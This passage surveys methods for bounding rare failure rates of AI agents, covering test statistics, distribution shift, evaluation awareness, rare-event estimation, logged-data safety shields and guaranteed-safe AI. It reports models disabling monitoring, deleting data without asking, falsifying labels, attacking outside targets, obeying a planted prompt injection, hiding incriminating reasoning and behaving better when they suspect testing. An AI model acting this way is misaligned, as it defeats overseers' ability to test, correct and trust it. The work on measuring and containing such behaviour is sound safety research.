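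For AI agents, the earlier evidence comes mostly from previous models and from the training process. Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview cites the lack of warning signs in earlier models and deliberate attempts by Anthropic researchers to train misaligned models. In these experiments, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. This is useful evidence about how easily training goes wrong, but the experiments used much weaker models, which Anthropic says significantly limits what they imply about Mythos Preview.

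In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR doubted a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 because it thought the model's training differed too much from that of Opus 4.5 for the older model's behavior to provide strong assurance. METR also noted that Anthropic had never specified what frequency of misaligned behavior would count against its conclusion. Without such a number, an engineer can combine the test results with the earlier evidence only by intuition.

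### When use differs from testing

Everything so far assumes that test tasks and real tasks come from the same distribution. If they don't, two simple formulas give the correction. The first uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

d = max over events A of |P_use(A) − P_test(A)|

A failure is an event too, so if the limit on the failure rate is p in testing, it is p + d in use. With p = 0.0003 and d = 0.01, the limit in use is 0.0103, or 10,300 failures in a million tasks instead of 300. Nearly all of that limit comes from d, so a hundred times as much testing would barely lower it.

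This formula assumes the worst case, in which 1% of real tasks are of a kind missing from the tests and the agent fails every one of them. That is very pessimistic for ordinary mistakes. If the developer can show that the agent fails at most a tenth of unfamiliar tasks, the limit falls to about 0.0013, but this requires evidence about tasks that nobody has tested.

The second formula limits the failure rate in use to R × p, where no situation is more than R times as common in use as in testing. With R = 3, the limit in the example is 0.0009. R × p is a much better limit than p + d when the shift is mild everywhere. For example, when R = 2, d can be as large as 0.5, which would make p + d useless, while R × p is only twice p. But if any situation occurs in use and never in testing, R is infinite and only p + d still applies.

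### Finding d or R for an open-ended agent

R is easiest to estimate for agents with narrow jobs. A company with an invoice agent can count how often each kind of invoice arrives and test the agent in the same proportions. If foreign payments make up 4% of real invoices and 2% of the test set, then R is at least 2. But inputs in the same category may still differ in important ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. R would therefore have to hold for individual wordings, and a company can't count how often each wording occurs.

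A general agent has no such list of categories, so the most realistic tests replay real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final turn, while another model simulated its tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 runs (0.063%) for serious misaligned behavior, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 runs for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% upper confidence limit on Astra's flag rate is about 0.083%.

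OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was by showing a judge model pairs of runs, one original and one simulated, and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even a perfect judge can be right at most (1 + 2d − d²)/2 of the time on such pairs. This judge was right 57.4% of the time, so d is at least 0.077. Adding this to the limit on flags gives 7.8%, more than 90 times the limit from testing.

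Some of that distance probably reflects differences between models, since several models produced the original runs. A more serious problem is that a safety case needs a *maximum* for d, and a better judge might find differences that this one missed, much as better elicitation might reveal abilities that a capability test missed. A judge's failure to find differences can't prove that the distributions are close. OpenAI treats the results mainly as a signal about use inside the company, because outside customers have different tasks.

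Developers can further reduce the shift between testing and deployment by releasing the agent to a few users, counting its failures, and then admitting more users. METR reports that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Other tests can't easily replace this kind of evidence, but later users may bring different tasks, and the failures affect real people. Staged release is therefore suitable for measuring the rate of minor failures, such as booking the wrong flight, but not the rate of catastrophes.

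Replays and early use won't yield a useful R for attackers, because attackers can repeat any input that works until it is common. The measured rate also depends heavily on whose attacks the testers use. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection through outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%.

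A more ambitious idea is to choose a test distribution wide enough to include anything the agent could meet. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses this as a way to deal with unpredictable shifts. R would then be finite but probably enormous. If some situations are a million times as common in use as in testing, a limit of one failure in 10,000 in use requires a p below 10^−10. Showing this by sampling would take 30 billion trials without a failure, so the idea depends on finding another way to estimate such small probabilities.

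### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on another. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it complied at least once with 74%, so the test with one answer per request had missed nearly all the requests it would sometimes comply with.

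Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows the harmful behavior. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions

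−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ a × log n + b

when n is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between one in 100 and one in 1,000. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step, it will be about 1.8 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful behavior on about 1.7% of attempts, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably include none with a rate much above 0.01%.

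The main experiments used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Some errors were much larger, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted the whole distribution instead of its upper end, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

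These forecasts are good but not yet safety limits. They were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% limit should be too low no more than 5% of the time. A developer could add a margin, but Jones and colleagues leave estimating the uncertainty to later work. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. In a second set of experiments, they forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The forecasts were fairly accurate, but they covered answers to multiple-choice questions, which may differ a lot from what an agent does over a long task.

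Failure rates can also be estimated by importance sampling, which uses a version of the model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues adjust the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

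*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) estimates how often a model complies with a harmful request by blending the model with a less safe version in varying proportions. It measures how often the blends comply and extends the trend to the unblended original. On the small model Qwen 3 4B, this method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many runs. The comparison measured how well each method identified the requests that the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, but a safety case needs more than identifying those requests. The trend was also only observed empirically, so it may not hold for other models.

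A 30-fold gain in efficiency is valuable, but it lowers the limit only from one in 10,000 to roughly one in 300,000, still far from one in a billion. These methods also work only if the less safe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare failure that the less safe version doesn't share, the samples will probably not include it, and the estimate will be too low.

### Estimating probabilities from the inside

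Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, want to estimate much smaller probabilities by using the network's internals. Wu and Hilton built the first benchmark for this. They used transformers (the kind of network behind language models) with one, two or four layers, and eight distributions of input text. For each distribution, they ran about four billion random inputs to measure how often a given token was the model's top choice. The methods being tested then had to estimate probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 with far less computation.

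Wu and Hilton got the best results from importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the rare token. A second approach extrapolated from the distribution of the network's internal activations. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton corrected each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that correction, importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them.

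Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It first estimates how often the activations come somewhat close to producing the token, then how often those get closer still, and multiplies the results. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million, and every stage is common enough to sample. On average, the method's estimates were closer to the truth than those from the older activation method, but they varied more from token to token. The older method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Overestimating is the better error for a safety limit, and the older method scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily.

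The Alignment Research Center has since tried to do without samples altogether. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that calculates a network's average output from its weights by following an approximate probability distribution through the layers. Drawing N samples gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1/N. With about as much computation as N samples would take, the new algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error under 30%.

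*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling today's inputs would never reveal this, but a good enough estimate from the weights might. So far, estimating from the weights works only for simple, untrained networks with random weights. Training creates structure that the approximation ignores, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. No such estimate exists for current agents.

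### Evaluation awareness

In Hilton's example, a change in the date would cause the shift. A model can also cause a shift itself if it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. Evaluation awareness allows a model to underperform deliberately on a capability test, and it can hide the failures that a test of behavior is supposed to count.

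How much this matters depends on how many tests the model recognizes. Suppose it recognizes a share a of them and never fails those, while in real use it never thinks it is in a test. Unrecognized situations then make up 1 − a of the tests and all of real use, so

R = 1/(1 − a)

If the model recognizes half the tests, R is 2, and the limit from 10,000 clean trials rises from 0.0003 to 0.0006. If it recognizes 99.9% of them, R is 1,000 and the limit is 0.3, which is too high to be useful. Partial awareness is therefore a modest problem if recognition is random, but recognition probably isn't random. The scenarios that matter most, those that offer the model an unusually good opportunity to do harm, are likely to look more artificial than routine tasks.

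Measured rates of evaluation awareness have risen quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. For OpenAI's September 2026 system card, Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% at the second-highest setting. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo, earlier in 2026, cited strong awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

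In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task about the welfare of models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If awareness of being tested had prevented every falsification in half of Astra's runs, the rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. So awareness at the measured level can't easily explain the improvement. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model expressed awareness so often and testing lasted only three days.

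Apollo's caution seems justified, because its figures cover only awareness a model puts into words. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The true share of recognized tests could be well above half, and the formula becomes very sensitive as a approaches 1.

Replaying real work makes models much less aware of being tested. In OpenAI's simulation with past Codex tasks, Astra expressed this awareness in 9.6% of runs, far below Apollo's figures. The rate in the original traffic was only 0.76%, so something about the simulation probably revealed that it was a test. OpenAI treats the 0.76% with caution because it comes from a mix of models, and prefers to rely on the judge's comparison of paired runs.

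### Whether awareness changes behavior

A model might recognize a test and still behave as it would otherwise. The best way to check whether awareness of being tested affects behavior is to change that awareness directly. Hobbhahn reports that removing it increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior, so at least some of the good behavior in those tests depended on the model suspecting that it was being tested.

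OpenAI's evidence is weaker but more reassuring. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had expressed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set, so expressed awareness does not account for Astra's advantage. But this comparison can't detect unspoken awareness. If both models behaved better in the simulation, their relative rates could stay the same while the absolute rates, which a safety case needs, were both too low.

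Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may see no reason to be careful. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which every tool response was simulated and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. More explicit instructions against using the internet reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

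If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the 12% rate greatly overstates the danger in real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that parts of a real environment were simulated. A model prone to the same mistake could also attack real systems. The institute was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the results. Until testers know whether awareness of a simulation raises or lowers the failure rate, and by how much, they can't correct for it by adding a fixed allowance.

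More realistic tests would help, as would repeating, on each new model, the experiments that suppress awareness. But even a long clean record in real use is not conclusive. Anthropic considers it possible in principle, though very unlikely for its earlier models, that a model is so unwilling to be caught that for many months after release it does nothing harmful or acts only in ways nobody notices. For such a model, more clean trials would not lower the limit on the failures that matter, so the safety case would have to rely on the ceiling on covert capabilities instead.

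## Uncertainty sets learned from an agent's logs

A measured failure rate no longer applies once the developer replaces the model. The software and files that an agent works on usually change less often than the model does, and the agent's logs record how they responded to each action. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses such logs to bound the chance that an agent does irreversible harm during a task, whichever model chooses the actions.

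An uncertainty set learned from an agent's logs is the closest match to a classical disturbance bound among the candidates. The language model is the controller, and the disturbance is the environment's uncertain response to each action. The set contains all the response probabilities that are consistent with the logs. A filter called a shield, placed between the model and its tools, blocks actions that are not on a permitted list.

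Engineers could instead try to bound the model's own errors. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys language models that supervise industrial controllers, and treats a hallucination (a plausible but false output) as a bounded disturbance. If a false output can shift the controller's settings only by a limited amount, standard theory limits the effect. But this argument needs a bound on the disturbance, and Du and Chan report that earlier surveys in neighboring fields all identify that bound as what is missing. Baheri and Wei's method doesn't need one, because its guarantee holds even if the model picks the worst permitted action at every step.

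### From transcripts to a table of outcomes

Hardly any two transcripts of an agent's work are the same, so nobody can estimate what follows each one. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a state made up of the answers to a few true-or-false questions, which engineers choose for the application. Actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person.

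The main example is a simulated file system. Each state is defined by whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 states. In each state the agent can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt, so there are 96 combinations of state and action.

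For each combination of state and action, engineers list every state that could come next and estimate its probability from the logs. If an agent without confirmation reads a file 4,000 times and obtains confirmation 2,010 times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.5025.

The number of observations can depend on their outcomes, which can distort the average. For example, an agent may stop using a tool once it fails. Baheri and Wei avoid this by fixing the number of observations for each combination before anyone looks at the logs. They use the first observations up to that number and discard the rest. If a combination has too few, the method treats every probability distribution over the listed outcomes as possible. A company that has already examined its logs would need fresh data or a different statistical method.

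### The error radius and the worst case

The estimates come from finite samples, so each has an error radius around it. The distance between two sets of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. The radius is

β = sqrt((2/n) × ln((2^k − 2) × R/δ))

n is the number of observations used for the combination, and k is the number of outcomes on its list, which must be at least two. R is the number of combinations whose probabilities need estimating. δ is the accepted chance that the true probabilities lie outside the radius for at least one combination.

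With n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 15 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 6.4 and the radius is about 0.057. When there are only two outcomes, the errors in their estimated probabilities are equal and opposite, so each true probability is within 0.028 of its estimate. Halving the radius takes four times as much data. The radius grows fairly slowly as more outcomes are listed, reaching about 0.079 with ten.

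A recursion then finds the worst case over a whole task. Let V_j(s) be the highest possible chance of harm from state s with j actions left:

V_j(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over probabilities q within the radius, of Σ q(s′) × V_{j−1}(s′)

V is 1 in any harmful state and 0 once the agent has halted. When no actions are left, V is also 0 in every other state. The computation starts with no actions left and works backwards to T actions left, the full length of the task.

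Suppose an action has two listed outcomes, normal continuation and irreversible harm, and that none of its 4,000 logged uses caused harm. The estimated probability of harm is zero, but the highest probability within the radius is 0.028. The bound on the risk of harm is 0.028 with one action left, 0.056 with two and about 0.25 with ten. If the risk budget is 5%, the shield can't allow the agent to repeat this action freely.

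The algorithm that builds the shield starts by permitting every action, then forbids actions one at a time, preferring those that lower the bound most for the least loss of usefulness. It stops when the bound is within the budget. It always finds a shield that qualifies, because permitting only HALT does, but that shield may be useless. Engineers can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it, because the statistical claim is about the environment's probabilities and holds for every shield at once.

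The bound then holds, with confidence 1 − δ, for every controller that takes only permitted actions, including future models and models hijacked by prompt injection. Simpler shields often don't guarantee this. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which a standard shield permits two actions that each look acceptable under a 10% risk limit, but an agent that takes both exceeds the limit. The paper also proves that no shield in its framework can both guarantee the limit and be as permissive as possible, so some loss of usefulness is unavoidable there. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a similar guarantee from learned probabilities by restricting how the agent may randomize among its actions. This is more flexible than banning actions, but it requires control over the agent's action probabilities.

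### What the certificate assumes

Baheri and Wei make four assumptions.

- The facts are sufficient. Given the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what happens next, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- Harm is permanent. Once the system is in a harmful state, no action takes it out.
- Stopping is safe. From any state that is not already harmful, HALT ends the task without harm.
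- The environment treats all controllers alike. Its response depends on the state and the action, not on which model chose the action.

The guarantee also requires a complete list of possible outcomes for every combination. Including impossible outcomes only loosens the bound.

The second assumption is mostly a matter of definition. The third can fail for tasks that are dangerous to leave half done, such as the flight rebooking described earlier.

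The fourth is reasonable for a file system, which handles a delete command the same way whoever issues it. It is doubtful for email, because a persuasive model may get a colleague's approval where a clumsy one was refused. Engineers could treat persuasive and clumsy messages as different actions, but they would need a reliable way to tell them apart. The certificate also lapses if the environment changes, for example when a software update alters what a command does.

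### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had 16 moves to cross from one corner to the other around a block of unsafe cells, and each move had a 0.16 probability of slipping. From 12,000 logged episodes, the method built a shield with a certified risk of 0.072, below the limit of 0.10. The true worst-case risk was 0.009. An adversarial controller that chose the most dangerous permitted moves reached the unsafe block in about 1% of 40,000 episodes.

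The certificate was thus correct but eight times too high, so the shield restricted the agent more than necessary. It forbade 50.5% of the available actions, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged data instead of a fixed number of observations.

They then drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes, 2,500 and 12,000 episodes, and built a new shield from each. In all 200 cases the true worst-case risk was below both the certificate and the budget. The average true risk rose from 0.002 to 0.008 with the larger datasets, because better estimates allowed the shields to forbid less. These results support the mathematics and the code, but the grid satisfies the assumptions by construction, so the experiment can't test whether a real agent's environment does.

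The file system is closer to an agent's work. The agent has to get confirmation and then make an authorized change to production files. It can cause harm by changing permissions in the production directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending something out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes in which a competent scripted agent did neither, so they contained no examples of harm. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and repeated the comparison 200 times.

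| Basis of the shield | Certified risk | Risk under an adversarial controller | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities, treated as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Behavior of the logged agent only | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Ban on anything seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Worst case within the error radius | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

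The competent agent completed about 99% of its tasks behind all five shields. But because the logs contained no harm, the shield that treated its estimates as exact wrongly certified zero risk, and an adversary then caused harm in every repetition. Baheri and Wei's method avoided this mistake using only data from normal operation, because it treats an action missing from the logs as maximally uncertain and blocks it if it could lead to harm.

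The zero in the last row probably has little to do with the logged probabilities. With radii near 0.057, any permitted route to harm would have kept the bound visibly above zero. The shield seems to have closed every listed route by forbidding four of the 96 combinations, so the remaining actions can't cause harm whatever their probabilities are. This is a strong form of safety, but it depends almost entirely on the engineers' lists.

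The probabilities matter when a useful action can cause harm and the shield has to permit it. Suppose no logged use of such an action has caused harm, and the safety case requires a risk below 0.1% over ten uses. With two outcomes and the same R and δ as before, the radius formula requires about 320 million logged uses. The rule for clean test records in the previous section, adjusted for 15 combinations, requires only about 57,000. A tighter formula for rare events would therefore greatly reduce the number of logged uses needed, though even 57,000 uses of one action in one state is a lot for most agents.

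### Seven controllers behind one shield

The method's most distinctive intended advantage is that a developer can change the model and keep the certificate. Baheri and Wei tested this with seven controllers: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two randomness settings each. They used the same shield for all of them, built from the scripted agent's logs, and ran each controller for 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

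Without the shield, each controller caused harm in between 0% and 84.7% of episodes. No controller caused harm in the 1,050 episodes run with the shield. With 95% confidence, each controller's rate of harm with the shield is therefore at most about 2%, and the average rate across controllers is at most 0.29%.

In the run without randomness, the largest model followed the planted instruction to the end in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The shield stopped all 31 attacks by blocking the deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. With the shield, the middle model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to change permissions before obtaining confirmation, but when the shield blocked that call and prompted the model again, it often went back for the confirmation. The smallest model, also without randomness, always began with a forbidden call and never completed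 the task.

All three are weak by current standards. The proof would also apply to a more capable agent, since it covers the worst permitted behavior of any controller. But its assumptions would be less likely to hold, because such an agent is more likely to find an effect that the engineers left off their lists.

### The cost of hidden history

The assumption that the facts are sufficient is the hardest to defend. An agent's past can affect the next outcome in ways that a few true-or-false facts don't record. Let η be the largest distance between the outcome probabilities that two different histories can produce when the state and action are the same. Baheri and Wei prove that the bound then rises by at most

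T × η / 2

because at each of the T steps, hidden history can move at most η/2 of the probability towards harm.

The file-system tasks allowed ten actions (T = 10) and a risk budget of 0.05. An η of 0.01 would add 0.05, which is the whole budget. So the facts can omit almost nothing that matters, unless the rest of the certificate leaves some of the budget unused.

Baheri and Wei checked whether an action's outcome also depended on the state before the current one. They found no significant dependence in any of the 15 combinations with enough data. The largest distance they observed was 0.084. When they shuffled the data to remove any real dependence, 95% of the shuffles gave a largest distance below 0.201, so chance alone could easily produce 0.084.

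But an η of 0.084 would add 0.42 to the bound, more than eight times the budget. The test is too noisy to show that η is below 0.01. This noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing it from 0.2 to 0.01 would take roughly 400 times as many logs, or 1.6 million episodes instead of 4,000. Even then, the test would cover only the combinations that occur often in the logs and only the most recent step of history.

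The test can still catch large mistakes. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, it flagged four of the seven combinations it could check. They say it can refute a set of facts but never certify one.

Longer tasks require a smaller η. For a budget of 0.05, the largest tolerable value falls from 0.01 for ten actions to 0.0005 for 200 and 0.0001 for 1,000. Sampling error accumulates in the same way. By Baheri and Wei's formula, a task ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many logs to keep that error within the same limit. The method therefore suits an agent that makes a few calls and finishes much better than one that works on a project for days.

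The formula gives a worst case, however, because it assumes that every shift moves probability towards harm. Engineers can get a tighter bound by adding η to each radius and rerunning the recursion. If the shield has closed every listed route to harm, as it seems to have done in the file system, the bound stays at zero for any η.

Hidden history then matters mainly when it creates an outcome that nobody listed. Suppose an agent saves a script early in a task. Forty calls later, it runs the project's tests, which call the script and delete the production database. Running tests is normally harmless, so the engineers did not list deletion as an outcome, and no true-or-false fact records what the script contains. Neither the radius nor T × η / 2 covers this case, because both assume complete lists.

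More facts would help, but each new one can double the number of states. Twenty facts and 50 types of action give about 52 million combinations of state and action. Most would never appear in the logs, and the shield would have to block any of those that might lead to harm. More facts also spread the data more thinly. On the grid, when Baheri and Wei conditioned their test on the previous action as well as the previous state, no combination had enough data to test.

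Ordinary software can check whether an agent has write permission, but it can't reliably check facts that require judgment, such as whether a message contains a trade secret. *MENTOR* (2026), a shield for tool-using agents, uses a language model to translate tool calls and their results into structured events, then applies fixed rules to those events. The rules are predictable, but they can permit a harmful call if the model labels an event incorrectly. A safety case that used such labels would need a separate bound on labeling errors, including those an attacker deliberately causes.

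### Guardrails that learn to recover

Baheri and Wei's shield can block an action or stop the task, but it can't suggest a better action. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a predictive guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

They start from a margin, which measures how far the system is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on:

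V(s) = max over policies of min over time of the margin

A policy here is a rule for choosing actions. If the value is negative, failure has become unavoidable. Control theory normally finds a safe set this way, but Pandya and colleagues estimate the value from text descriptions, using a small language model trained by trial and error in a simulator. The guardrail allows the agent's action if the estimated value afterwards is positive, and otherwise substitutes its own action.

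A shopping example shows why looking ahead helps. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. An unguarded agent removed several cheap items first and ended at $118.98. No single removal looked dangerous, but together they made failure unavoidable. The guardrail left two items worth $40.94. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

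In simulated driving, the guardrail failed in 18.8% of runs. A version with full access to the simulator's state failed in 13.2%, and a text-based model trained on that version's choices failed in 16.2%. The other text-based methods, which had no help from that version, failed in more than half. The guardrail also overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions after which its recovery attempts would fail.

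The value function describes the closest approach to failure, but training yields only an estimate of it. Pandya and colleagues prove no bound on the estimate's error, so a positive estimate doesn't guarantee safety. A developer could measure how often the guarded agent fails, but this would have all the limitations of measured failure rates. Training also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm, and few areas of a general agent's work have one. The method looks promising as an extra safeguard, particularly where stopping is unsafe, but it can't serve as the disturbance bound.

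### Bounds on behavioral drift

A third approach bounds how far an agent's behavior departs from its specification. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, defines a drift score between 0 and 1 that combines two quantities. One is the weighted share of the specification's rules that the agent is breaking, and the other is how much its recent mix of actions differs from a reference mix. The score D is assumed to follow

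dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

where α is the rate at which behavior drifts on its own, γ is the strength of the corrections, and the last term is random noise of size σ. Under this equation the score settles around an average of α/γ. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.5, the average is 0.2, and doubling the strength of the corrections halves it.

The theorem is correct, but the equation assumes most of the conclusion, because the term −γD pulls the score back whenever it rises. Bhardwaj's evidence that real agents behave like this is weak. In 12-turn sessions with four models, the equation explained between 49% and 75% of the variation. A score that followed the equation would, on average, change fastest at the start and then level off. GPT-5.2's score instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth, and the other models also drifted more in the second half.

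In another experiment, Bhardwaj removed the corrections altogether, which according to the theorem should have increased drift. Each of the four models had the same average score, to three decimal places, with and without corrections. This suggests that the corrections had no measurable effect on drift in those sessions.

Even a correct bound on drift would be a poor bound on harm, because the drift score is an average over many rules. The contract in these tests had 12 rules that software could check. With equal weights and the default formula, breaking one of them adds 0.05 to that turn's score, even if it is the ban on unauthorized trades. Bhardwaj counts violations of the most serious rules separately, but the drift theorem does not limit them. The score may be useful as an alarm for gradual changes in tone or habits.

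A follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), restates the theorem and describes the drift equation as "carried, not tested". None of its experiments estimates α, γ or σ. It also offers a certificate for the reliability of teams of agents, based on how often they succeed and fail together. Because that certificate is based on measurements of the agents themselves, it stops being valid whenever a developer upgrades one of the models. Baheri and Wei's certificate stays valid after an upgrade as long as the new model can't produce an outcome the engineers didn't list.

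## Sets of world models and bounds on the probability of harm

Baheri and Wei's certificate covers a short list of outcomes for a few types of tool call. A more ambitious approach is to model everything around the agent that affects safety, and prove that the agent is acceptably safe in every world the model allows. The set of allowed worlds is the disturbance bound, so the guarantee depends on whether the real world is in that set.

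### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs, each with three parts. The world model predicts how an agent's outputs will affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the agent meets the specification in the model, and ideally proves that the probability of a violation is below some number. The agent can remain a black box because its outputs reach the world only after passing the verifier's check.

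Formally, the world model is a function of the current state s and the agent's action a:

m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation

If the set contains one distribution, the model makes an ordinary probabilistic forecast. If it contains several, the model doesn't specify how likely each is, and the verifier has to show that the agent is safe under all of them. The function m therefore plays the same role as the uncertainty set W in the control model. Dalrymple and colleagues want m to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to include too much rather than too little.

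They concede that nobody is likely to build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They instead propose listing what people might do, without assigning probabilities. Suppose an agent emails a draft contract to a colleague, who may approve it, ignore it or forward it to the other party. The verifier then has to show that all three responses are acceptable. A longer list is more likely to include what the colleague does, but fewer emails will pass verification.

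The world may be too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both points seem right. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an agent needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every way a plan could cause harm.

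### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to build such a system. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called it a gatekeeper. AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of one setting, such as an electricity grid, and would search for safety proofs that a much simpler program could check. A specification might limit the probability that the agent injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The guarantee would cover an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, rather than the finite list of questions in a test.

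Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be in areas that scientists already understand in principle and that are not too chaotic to predict. Those are sensible criteria for a demonstration, but much of a general agent's work, such as negotiating by email, doesn't meet them.

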